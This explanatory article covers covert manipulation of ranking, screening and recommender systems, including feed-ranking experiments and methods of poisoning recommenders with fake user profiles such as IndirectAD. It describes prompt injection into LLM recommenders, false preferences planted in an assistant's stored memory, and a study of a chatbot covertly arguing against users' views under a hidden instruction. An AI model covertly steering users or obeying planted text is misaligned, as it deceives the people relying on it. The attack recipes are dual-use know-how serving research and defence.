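# Covert manipulation of ranking, screening and recommendation algorithms

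## What these systems do and where they can be tampered with

A ranking system scores items and shows them in order of score, as search engines and social media feeds do. A screening system scores people or cases and passes on those above a cut-off, as when an employer's program sends some résumés to a recruiter and leaves the others unread. A recommender system predicts what each user will want and shows a short personal list, such as the next videos to watch or products to go with the one in the basket. These programs determine much of what people read and buy, and they influence who gets an interview and which patients get treatment.

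Covert manipulation of a ranking, screening or recommendation system is a deliberate change to its inputs or to how it works, unknown to the people who rely on it, that alters outcomes and harms someone. The person harmed might be a shopper who buys a worse kettle or an applicant who loses a place to somebody less suitable. The manipulator may be an outsider, an ordinary user, a vendor, an employee or the system's owner. What each of them can do depends on how the system produces its scores.

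### From record to score

Many of these systems have the same line of arithmetic at their core:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, a number that describes the item or the person looking at it. Each w is a weight, which sets how much that feature counts. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the features on the social network X include an author's verification status and a post's predicted topic. A résumé program might use years of experience and the overlap between the résumé and the job advertisement.

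In 2023 Twitter, now X, became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out. For each post and viewer, a model predicts how likely the viewer is to reply, repost, like and so on. The formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives the weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose the model predicts a 2 per cent chance of a reply, 1 per cent of a repost and 10 per cent of a like. Those three terms add up to 13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.33, of which the reply contributes 0.27. X published new weights in August 2026 that lower a reply to 5.0, which would reduce its contribution here to 0.10.

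*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the 2026 code, explains that the weight for an abuse report, minus 234, multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post. The formula doesn't count reports already received. Such weights are easy to misread, and some users divided 234 by 0.5, the weight for a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Fake reports don't directly lower a post's score, though they could still affect the post through the training of the model or through moderation systems outside the formula.

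The predictions come from a model with internal weights of its own, which nobody sets by hand. The model learns them from past behaviour. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, write the learning step as

Θ* = arg min L(f(D))

where D is the recorded data, f is the recommender, L measures how far its predictions miss, and Θ* is the set of internal weights that makes the miss as small as possible. Engineers repeat the step as new data arrives. On Twitter every like, retweet and follow feeds a later update of the model, as F-Secure's *How AI is already being poisoned against you* describes it.

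Much of what the model learns is a version of collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a user based on the behaviour of users with similar histories. Amazon used it in the late 1990s for "customers who bought this also bought that". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* calls the behavioural record the fuel of the whole engine, and estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos.

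People choose the outer weights, the 13.5 and the 0.5, or choose what those weights should achieve. Facebook's 2018 formula combined learned probabilities with weights that staff had defined by hand. Instagram sets its weights by automatic search. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) describes how the company tunes its feed by online Bayesian optimisation, which tries out settings on live traffic and uses the results to pick the next ones. The search targets a few company-wide measures of success. Because it sets all the weights jointly, adding a new term disturbs the balance among the existing ones.

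A system first gathers candidates, since scoring everything would take too long. On X, a few thousand posts become candidates, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the feed. Other rules adjust the result. For example, X multiplies the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625, and that of a post from a stranger by 0.75. Platforms also use estimates unrelated to the viewer's taste, such as how likely an item is to be clickbait or to come from a fake account. *Recommended Selves* (2026) treats these estimates as part of the full ranking algorithm but not of its engagement-predicting core.

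Screening a résumé or a patient record takes fewer steps. The software converts the text or scan into numbers, calculates a score from them, and compares the score with a cut-off. In a ranked list, positions are relative, so pushing a rival down works about as well as moving oneself up. With a fixed cut-off, lowering a rival's score doesn't help, and a small change to a score matters only if that score is already near the cut-off.

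Some companies use large language models (LLMs), which have learned to read and write language from very large amounts of text, to turn product descriptions into better features for an ordinary recommender. Others let the LLM make the recommendation itself, in which case no line of code sets how much a good review counts. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, list Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus among the systems already in commercial use.

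### Five places to tamper

Take a kettle on a shopping site, and a seller who wants it higher up than it deserves.

Sellers write their items' titles and descriptions, so this text is the easiest input to tamper with. Wang, Cui and colleagues use the term "textual attack" for subtle, malicious changes to an item's description that promote or demote it, and they consider recommenders built on LLMs especially vulnerable. If an LLM reads the description, a seller can also try prompt injection, which means placing text in a document or link to steer an LLM that reads it. Job applicants have the same access to their own résumés. Attackers can also alter medical images. Researchers at Harvard Medical School added a little engineered noise, invisible to the eye, to an image that a model had correctly classed as benign, and the model then classed it as malignant with full confidence. Harvard Magazine's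 *AI and adversarial attacks* (2019) named insurance fraud as a possible motive. Adding such noise usually takes more expertise than rewording a title, since the attacker has to compute the noise using the model or a similar one.

Once the kettle is on sale, shoppers leave engagement signals, the recorded actions (such as clicks, likes, views and follows) that a platform uses to rank content. Anyone with an account can produce them. In F-Secure's example, someone repeatedly visits two products in sequence, and the shopping site learns to recommend the second to people who looked at the first. The manipulator has to know which actions count. Published weights help with that, but they don't show how many fake replies it takes to shift a prediction.

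The same false clicks do longer-lasting damage if they enter the model's training data. Data poisoning means adding to or altering that data to skew later outputs. A shilling attack is a form of data poisoning that uses fake user profiles to promote or demote a chosen item. Wang, Gao and colleagues describe poisoning as one optimisation inside another. The platform trains its model on the real and fake data, and the attacker chooses the fake data that will move the trained model furthest towards the attacker's goal. Real attackers rarely know the model or have its data, so they may practise on a substitute they have built themselves. Because fake accounts cost money and too many attract notice, researchers report the size of an attack as a poisoning ratio, the number of attacker-controlled accounts or records divided by the total. A common measure of success is the hit ratio at 20 (HR@20),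 the share of real users who find the target item among their top 20 recommendations.

A vendor that supplies training data, or an employee who labels it, can bias a system directly, without using fake accounts. Scientific American's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident* warned early on that someone might secretly introduce bias on purpose, at a time when most of the discussion concerned accidental bias.

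The seller of the kettle can't change the weights and settings, but people inside the company that runs the system can. On X the outer weights are plain constants in a configuration file. One documented change raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. In systems that use an LLM, the nearest equivalent is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before any user's message. One sentence added there could make the model favour a brand. The model's vendor could also build in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

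Outsiders who suspect manipulation can press for an audit, a structured test of a system's outputs or records by someone other than the team that runs it. Published code gives them some of the information they need. When X released its code in August 2026, it included the filters for problematic content, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. But according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the company has not published information about the training data or the final version of the AI model in X's feed, and much could be hidden there.

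The newest place to tamper is an AI assistant's memory. Wang, Cui and colleagues describe recommenders that act as agents, keeping notes on the user, calling on outside tools and refining their choices as they go. Suppose a shopper's assistant reads a web page containing a planted line saying that this shopper trusts a certain brand of kettle, and stores it. The planted preference can then bias recommendations for months, long after the page is gone, even if nobody has tampered with the shop's own ranking.

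| Point of tampering | Who can reach it | What that person must know |
|---|---|---|
| The item's own text or image | Sellers, applicants, website owners, whoever submits a record | Which words or details raise the score; trial and error may be enough |
| Users' recorded behaviour | Any user; outsiders who buy or create accounts | Which actions count, and what fake activity looks like to the platform |
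| Training data | Outsiders through fake accounts; data vendors; employees who collect or label | Roughly how the model learns |
| Weights, settings and system prompt | Employees, software vendors, the owner | Where the setting sits, what it moves and who reviews changes |
| An assistant's stored memory | Authors of pages and links that the assistant reads; its vendor | What the assistant stores and when it looks it up |

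### What counts as manipulation

This kind of manipulation is sometimes called "tuning the algorithm", but the phrase has no established technical meaning as the name of an attack, and it can mislead because engineers routinely tune algorithms for legitimate reasons. Researchers use the terms poisoning, shilling, prompt injection and gaming. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Gaming an algorithm* defines gaming as an attempt to manipulate an algorithm to gain attention, for example by getting content into a trending list or the top ten search results. The definition requires neither secrecy nor harm, so it covers a lot of behaviour that nobody would want to punish.

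Secrecy and harm matter because honest people use the same techniques. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which studies the reverse problem of machines manipulating people, finds that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *Detecting and Quantifying Malicious Activity with Simulation-based Inference* (Gambardella, State and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes deceit by malicious users, who misrepresent their motives or identity to promote or demote content.

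Whether search engine optimisation counts as an attack depends on the definition. Google's original algorithm, PageRank, rated a page by the links it received from other well-linked pages, partly to guard against rings of sites that linked to one another to fake popularity. An industry still developed to improve pages' positions, sometimes by "black hat" methods, and Google changed its algorithms in response. Optimisation could be called an attack because it raises a page without making it more useful and pushes other pages down. But much of the work consists of writing clear titles and descriptions, which also help readers, and site owners do it under their own names. Under Gambardella and colleagues' definition, a ring of sham sites is an attack but a clear title is not, which seems right.

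People disagree more about tailored résumés. A researcher quoted by Adversa AI found that keywords from the job description could push a résumé towards the top, and called this "a kind of hack to the recruiting process". That description is partly fair, because the keywords don't change the applicant's ability and the recruiter may take the score for a measure of it. But applicants have always echoed the advertisement, and if the words are true, the employer learns something accurate about them. One fair test is how the recruiter would react on finding out. A recruiter probably wouldn't mind that an applicant had borrowed the advertisement's wording, but would reject one who had invented experience or added text that only the software can see.

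The test works less well for crowds. Gambardella and colleagues caution against sorting accounts into attackers and genuine users, since attackers often stir up grievances that real people already hold and then share themselves. Gig workers or fans who agree to act together to influence an algorithm, known as algorithmic collective action, are also real people with real aims, even if the platform doesn't know about their agreement. The Prindle Institute (2022) raised the same problem about people in authority, asking when it becomes wrong to use knowledge of an algorithm after police officers had used theirs to influence events in their favor.

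Tampering is hardest to define when a system's owner is responsible, because someone has to choose every weight and no setting is neutral. Facebook's 2018 formula deliberately favoured friends and family over brands, even where that reduced short-term engagement, and it would be odd to call that an attack. An owner can reasonably claim the same freedom as a newspaper editor, who decides what goes on the front page without having to disclose a formula. The claim weakens when the company tells people that the order reflects their own interests and then quietly lifts its favourites, because users and advertisers are relying on a description that the company knows to be false. Suspicion alone is weak evidence of this, though. Many conservative users already felt that Twitter was limiting their reach under Jack Dorsey, well before the present owner, and Leibniz-HBI notes that the criteria for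 amplifying or restricting posts were unclear then too.

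## How a small change in ranking changes outcomes

A slight change in a score can make a large difference to what people see or get, so a manipulator rarely needs to move a score far. Items with nearly equal scores swap places easily, and readers give most of their attention to the top of a list. A strict cut-off lets few people through, many of them by a narrow margin.

### Close scores and strict cut-offs

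Suppose a system scores items on relevance and engagement, with weights of 0.60 and 0.40. Item A has relevance 0.80 and engagement 0.50. Item B has relevance 0.74 and engagement 0.58.

A: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.680

B: 0.60 × 0.74 + 0.40 × 0.58 = 0.676

A comes first. Now someone changes the weights to 0.55 and 0.45.

A: 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.665

B: 0.55 × 0.74 + 0.45 × 0.58 = 0.668

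B now comes first, though neither item has changed. The order flips once the relevance weight drops below 4/7, or about 0.571. Lowering the weight from 0.60 to 0.58 would not change the order of this pair, so a person who watches only the order of results could miss the change. The new weights also lift every other item whose engagement is high relative to its relevance. A manipulator who cares only about B would do better to raise B's own engagement score, since any score above 0.59 puts B first under the original weights.

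In a long list, many neighbouring items have nearly equal scores. If 2,000 posts have scores spread between 0 and 1, the average gap between neighbours is about 0.0005. The gaps are usually wider near the top, where there are fewer items, so moving up into first place usually takes a larger change in score than moving up one place in the middle.

When applicants must reach a cut-off score, the effect of a small deduction depends on how many of them score just above it. Suppose applicants' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and someone secretly subtracts one point from the score of every applicant in one group. The table shows how many applicants in that group pass, out of 100,000.

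| Cut-off | Pass without the penalty | Pass with the penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 46,017 | 8% |
| 60 | 15,866 | 13,567 | 14% |
| 70 | 2,275 | 1,786 | 21% |
| 80 | 135 | 97 | 28% |

The penalty removes the people who would have passed by less than a point. Because the curve falls steeply far out in the tail, these people are a larger share of everyone who would have passed without it when the cut-off is higher, but there are fewer of them. The penalty removes 2,299 people at a cut-off of 60 and 489 at a cut-off of 70. The penalty would also be hard to spot in a single hiring round. With 1,000 applicants from the group and a cut-off of 70, it lowers the expected number of passes from about 23 to 18, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

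### Position and feedback

People click on results partly because of where they appear in the list, a tendency known as position bias. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) cites click data from February 2017 in which the first three search results drew 62.3 per cent of clicks and the first page drew 88.6 per cent. A result that drops to the second page competes for the remaining 11 per cent or so. Some of this concentration arises because search engines try to put the best results first, but the paper also cites studies in which people favoured high-ranked results even when better ones were lower down.

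Employers have good reason to favor the top of a ranking. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) models a hiring manager who must pick one candidate to interview from an imperfect ranking. If the manager knows nothing else, the best choice is always the top candidate. Knowing which candidates already have jobs can justify looking further down the list, but in the main version of the model, a more accurate ranking never justifies looking further and may justify stopping sooner. This suggests that a manipulator gains most by corrupting a ranking that people are right to trust.

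Attention also feeds back into later rankings, because many systems learn from clicks. Take items A and B again, and suppose the altered weights stay in place for a week before someone restores the originals. B gets extra clicks during its week in first place. If those clicks raise its engagement score from 0.58 to above 0.59, B stays first under the original weights, and anyone who inspects the settings will find nothing wrong. A platform can weaken this loop by discounting the clicks an item gets because of its position, but it has to estimate how many there are.

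Political feeds may create a feedback loop in which users engage with posts that match their views, and the algorithm treats that engagement as approval and shows them more of the same. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024) call this a major hypothesis about how feeds polarise people and describe the evidence as mixed.

### Search rankings and voters

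The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published the five best-known experiments on ranking and opinion in 2015. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee. In the four American experiments, people read short biographies of two candidates, said whom they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine and then chose again. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages favouring the first candidate at the top, another saw those favouring the second at the top, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

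The largest of the four experiments had 2,100 participants, recruited online. They chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election. Most knew little about either candidate. Before searching, between 45 and 48 per cent of each group preferred Gillard. Afterwards, 70 per cent preferred her in the group whose results favoured her, compared with 54 per cent in the control group and 33 per cent in the group whose results favoured Abbott. All the groups had the same pages in their results, so the order of the pages must account for the 37-point gap between the two groups with biased rankings.

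Epstein and Robertson instead report "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in the number of people in the biased groups who would vote for the favoured candidate. That number rose from 701 to 961, or 37.1 per cent. The net gain of 260 votes is 19 per cent of the 1,400 people in those groups. The 37.1 per cent figure is easy to mistake for the share of voters who can be swayed, and the researchers describe it that way at one point.

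The fifth experiment was closer to real life, taking place during India's 2014 national election with 2,150 voters who had not yet voted and knew the three main candidates well. Vote manipulation power fell to 10.6 per cent. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that this measure combines shifts towards rival candidates, whereas a real manipulator would favour only one. She calculates that the Indian rankings moved between 2 and 4 per cent of all participants, depending on the candidate.

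Two widely quoted figures also rest on selected data. According to Zweig, the claim that biased rankings can shift "20% or more" of undecided voters comes from the Indian data after Epstein and Robertson excluded 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They justified the exclusion by arguing that a search company could learn not to show such people a biased ranking. The other figure, 80 per cent, is their result for moderate Republicans in the American sample, one of many subgroups they examined. Zweig warns that searching through many subgroups can turn up a huge effect by luck.

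To estimate the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn, Epstein and Robertson multiply three numbers:

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters who are online, u is the share who are undecided, and VMP is the vote manipulation power. Zweig also rejects the formula, but it's sound for a two-candidate race if the undecided start out evenly split. Only about half as many people switch as the VMP suggests, but each switch changes the margin by two votes, which makes up the difference. With 80 per cent of voters online and 10 per cent of them undecided, the American result gives a margin of 3.0 percentage points and the Indian one less than 1. Both margins are upper limits, reached only if every undecided voter who is online looks up the candidates on the biased engine and nothing they see later undoes the effect.

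Few participants noticed the bias. In the first laboratory experiment, with 102 people in San Diego, a quarter of those in the biased groups showed some awareness of it. Awareness fell when the researchers placed a single page favouring the other candidate near the top of the list, and it reached zero in the third experiment. In the online study, people who noticed the bias shifted towards the favoured candidate at least as much as the rest. Explicit warnings reduced the effect. As part of a set of experiments with 3,600 people, Epstein and colleagues repeated the online study using David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the rivals in Britain's 2015 election, as the candidates. Vote manipulation power was 39.0 per cent without a warning, 22.1 per cent with a banner saying that the results were biased, and 13.8 per cent when each result also carried a label showing whom it favoured.

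The effect also occurs outside elections. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same method with 1,137 people on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality, after screening out anyone with a strong opinion. Support for the favoured view rose by 17.8 to 30.9 per cent.

Google dismissed Epstein as a misguided amateur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019). The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* offered a more useful criticism. It acknowledged how consistent the results were but called the set-up an artificial simulation, in which people answer questions, search because they've been told to and then answer again. Many real voters never search for the candidates at all. Even a perfect experiment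 of this kind would show only what a biased ranking could do, not whether Google had ever produced one.

### Two experiments on X

Experiments on real feeds avoid some of this artificiality. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X and had them install a browser extension that could reorder the site's "For You" feed as it loaded. An LLM checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four counted as polarising. After three days without intervention, the extension moved such posts down for some people and added them for others over seven days, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

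Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that run from close to zero to more than 4 degrees. The final survey came a day after the experiment, so the study did not measure how long the shifts lasted beyond that. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no significant difference in either afterwards. About 74 per cent of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

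While the extension targeted one kind of post, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole algorithm as X ran it in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. Participants stayed on their assigned feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

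Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right among people who had been using the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. A combined index of political attitudes moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these attitudes among people who were used to having it on. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

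The accounts that people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27 per cent more often. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. Turning the algorithm off didn't undo those follows, so the activists' posts then appeared in these people's chronological feeds too. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

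Only 1,206 of the participants began on the chronological feed. They had chosen it over the default, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The shift also came mostly from Republicans and independents. A later version of X's feed, or a feed that leaned the other way, might have quite different effects.

The two experiments measure the effects ranking can have, but they aren't evidence of a covert attack. Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of people who had agreed to take part, and Gauthier and colleagues tested an option that X openly offered. Reports of undisclosed internal changes to X's feed are based on other evidence.

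### Why other studies found little or nothing

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues recount that this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Another of the 2020 experiments tested exposure to like-minded sources on Facebook and also found no effect on attitudes.

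These results fit the pattern on X, where switching the algorithm off had no effect either. This may be because Meta's users had spent years following accounts and joining groups under the algorithm's influence, and the experiment didn't undo that. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the Meta study didn't also test switching the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it. Alternatively, Facebook's algorithm may have had less of a political slant than X's did three years later.

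Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report a different kind of null result, from chatbots, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant with web search and other everyday features and randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of it. One group's version had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

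The hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the hidden instruction's effect on the full attitude scale was just statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because those participants answered the questions immediately after it.

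Covert persuasion was weak partly because it seldom happened. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. But people whose habits gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded than the others. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group. The instruction also had a drawback for the operator, because users in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

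A ranked feed orders posts every time a person looks at it, without needing a suitable moment in a conversation, and the reader sees no argument that might arouse suspicion. The chatbot result is therefore weak evidence about covert changes to a feed, but better evidence about a hidden instruction in a system prompt. Even there, Velez and colleagues note that their instruction was deliberately restrained and that an assistant drawing on biased sources might have had a larger effect.

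The studies also differ in how firmly people held the opinion that the researchers tried to change. Americans who knew almost nothing about Gillard and Abbott changed their views a great deal after one search, while Indian voters in the middle of a campaign changed theirs much less. Seven weeks of using X's algorithm changed people's views on current issues but not their party loyalty. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that such loyalties may take much longer to change. Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings about the other party in a week, but they had selected posts for their hostility, and the change was about two points on a 100-point scale.

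Political opinions are probably harder to change through ranking than most of the choices these systems influence. A shopper comparing two unfamiliar kettles has little prior opinion to overcome, like the Americans choosing between the Australian candidates Gillard and Abbott, and is probably easier to sway than a committed voter. A screening system can change an outcome without persuading anyone. If a hidden penalty lowers an applicant's score to 69.5 when the cut-off is 70, the recruiter never sees the application.

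## Fake users and ratings in recommender systems

A seller can manipulate a shop's recommender system without changing its software by adding to the data it learns from. The system treats a fake customer's history like any other, so a few accounts that buy or praise the right products can get an item recommended to people who would not otherwise have seen it. The number of accounts needed depends on how the system measures similarity between users or items.

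### How collaborative filtering finds neighbours

Collaborative filtering starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Some cells hold a rating, or a mark showing that the user bought or clicked on the item, but most are empty. The system predicts the missing values and recommends to each user the items with the highest predictions.

Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, set out two classic ways of doing this. The user-based method compares rows. To predict what Alice will think of a book, the system correlates her ratings with those of other users and keeps the 20 people most like her. It then looks at how far each of them rated the book above or below their own average:

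prediction = Alice's average + Σ(similarity × deviation) / Σ similarity

In one example, an author called Eve adds three fake users who all give her book the top rating. Before the attack, the system predicts Alice's rating from the genuine user most like her, and the prediction is 2 out of 5. After the attack, one of the fake users resembles Alice more closely than that genuine user does, so the prediction rises to 5.

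The item-based method compares columns to find items that the same people rated similarly to the book, then predicts Alice's opinion of the book from her own ratings of those items. Eve can't change genuine users' ratings, so she has to make her book look similar to something Alice already likes.

For items that people either have or don't have, a simple measure of similarity is

similarity = users who have both / √(users of the first × users of the second)

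Suppose a popular item has 100 users and the seller's target has 4, and nobody has both. Their similarity is 0. The seller adds five fake users who hold both items, so the popular item now has 105 users, the target has 9, and they share 5:

5 / √(105 × 9) = 0.16

A product with 100 real users, 12 of whom also chose the popular item, has a similarity to that item of 12 / √(105 × 100), or about 0.12. If the shop shows the closest match first, the popular item's buyers will now see the target ahead of this product.

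Four fake users would have been enough. An obscure target needs fewer fake users because the formula divides by the number of people who have it. If the target had 100 genuine users, the seller would need 13 fake ones. A more popular partner also increases the number needed. If the partner and its genuine neighbour each had 10,000 users, with 1,200 shared, the obscure target would need about 150 fake users to overtake the neighbour.

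Many systems reduce similarities that are based on only a few shared users, which weakens the attack. If the shop multiplied each similarity by the number of shared users divided by 50, the target would score 0.016 and the genuine neighbour 0.028.

Many newer recommenders use matrix factorisation instead of comparing rows or columns directly. This method gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the results. Training finds the numbers that best reproduce the filled cells. Items with many buyers in common tend to end up with similar numbers, so fake users who buy the same two items can make those items' numbers more similar here too.

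### What goes into a fake profile

*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the items in a fake profile into four kinds. The target item is the one the attacker wants to promote or demote. Selected items connect the profile to the intended audience. If the target is a kettle, they might include a toaster that likely buyers already own. Filler items make the account look like an ordinary customer's. The fourth kind is the rest of the catalogue, which the profile leaves unrated.

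Research on fake user profiles largely grew out of Lam and Riedl's *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), although O'Mahony and colleagues had already shown that injected users could push predicted ratings up or down. Lam and Riedl, whose research group ran the film site MovieLens, added between 25 and 100 fake users to a large set of film ratings. Each fake user rated every film, because practical systems discount users who have few ratings in common. In their random attack, the filler ratings were drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Their average attack instead gave each filler film a rating close to that film's average. Mobasher and colleagues describe two later designs, the bandwagon attack and the segmented attack.

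| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random ratings around the overall average | The overall average |
| Average | None | Each item's own average rating | The average for every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Best-sellers, with top marks | Random ratings | Which items are popular |
| Segmented | Favourites of one group, with top marks | Lowest marks worked best | What that group likes |

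The random attack was not very effective. The average and bandwagon attacks worked against user-based systems but did poorly against item-based ones, while the segmented attack also worked against item-based systems. One reason may be that a best-seller has so many genuine buyers that a few fake ones barely change its similarity scores, whereas a small group's favourites have fewer genuine buyers, so fake ones have more effect. The segmented attack also suits what most sellers want. Mobasher and colleagues point out that a children's fantasy writer would rather reach Harry Potter fans than gardeners.

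Lam and Riedl call promotion "pushing" and demotion "nuking". To demote an item, the fake users give it the lowest mark instead of the highest. This only works if the system records dislikes. A shop that learns from purchases has no negative signal to fake, so the attacker would have to promote the item's rivals. Yang and colleagues note that most research concentrates on promotion because attackers can demote an item by promoting others. Some attackers may not care about any particular item. A competing platform could gain by making all the recommendations worse, until users stop trusting them.

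This kind of deceit was already happening by 2004. Sony Pictures had admitted to using quotes from invented critics to promote its films, some eBay users had bought good feedback from other members, and Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders at least twice. Lam and Riedl also cite an experiment in which people shifted their ratings towards predictions that researchers had manipulated. Fake ratings can therefore lead real users to give similar ratings, which would remain after the platform had deleted the fake accounts.

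### Letting an algorithm choose the fake data

Fixed recipes such as the bandwagon attack leave a recognisable pattern. Researchers now more often use the nested optimisation outlined earlier, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write in two levels. If D is the real data and P the fake data, the attacker looks for

P* = arg max A(D, P, Θ*)

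subject to

Θ* = arg min L(f(D, P))

A measures the attacker's success, for instance by HR@20. The second line is the platform's usual training step with the fake data added. The attacker tries some fake data, trains the model on it, checks how far the target has risen, then adjusts the data and trains again, all with a limited number of accounts. Retraining after every adjustment is slow. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) replaces it with a few quick updates to the model and reports comparable results with much less computation.

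An outsider runs this loop on a substitute model trained on whatever data is available, such as reviews the platform has released for research. The attack transfers if profiles that work on the substitute also work on the real system. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can happen even when the two models have different designs. Both learn from the same kind of data, a record of who has which items, so a false link between two products in that record can influence both models.

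Attacks developed on a substitute model tend to work less well on the real platform as the substitute's data becomes less like the platform's. Yang and colleagues criticise several earlier attacks for assuming access to all the training data. Wang, Gao and colleagues describe CopyAttack, which, instead of inventing users, copies real users' histories from one platform to another and learns which of them best promote the target item.

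### IndirectAD and the trigger item

Even with optimisation, it is hard to promote an obscure item to people who have shown no interest in similar items. Mao and colleagues designed an attack, IndirectAD, that works through a second product, the trigger item, which is easier to promote to those people.

The attacker first tests candidate triggers on the substitute model, running one round of optimisation for each and choosing the one that responds best. The attacker then creates fake users whose histories include both the trigger and the target, and an algorithm adjusts the rest of each history to promote both items at once. The trigger has the same role as the popular item in the similarity example. When Mao and colleagues instead chose triggers that the intended audience already ranked highly, the effect was less than half as large.

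They tested the attack on four public data sets: Amazon ratings of books and of art supplies, activity on the games platform Steam, and MovieLens film ratings. The attacker saw half of each data set, and the poisoning ratios were 0.1 and 0.05 per cent of that half. The recommender then trained on the whole data set. The table gives HR@20, in per cent, for a matrix factorisation model called WRMF under this attack and under an earlier one that promotes the target directly.

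| Data set | Fake users | No attack | Direct attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Amazon Books | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Amazon Arts | 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Amazon Arts | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Steam | 15 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Steam | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| MovieLens | 3 | 5.36 | 5.57 | 6.51 |
| MovieLens | 1 | 5.82 | 5.36 | 6.20 |

On Amazon Books, ten fake users raised the target's hit ratio from zero to 1.14 per cent and five raised it to 0.38 per cent, while the direct attack did not raise it with either number. WRMF was both the attacked model and the substitute, so these figures don't test whether the attack transfers between designs. Mao and colleagues tested transfer by using the same method against two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. On Books, the hit ratio was 0.76 per cent for both at the higher poisoning ratio. At the lower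 one, it was 0.10 per cent for ItemAE and 0.48 per cent for Mult-VAE.

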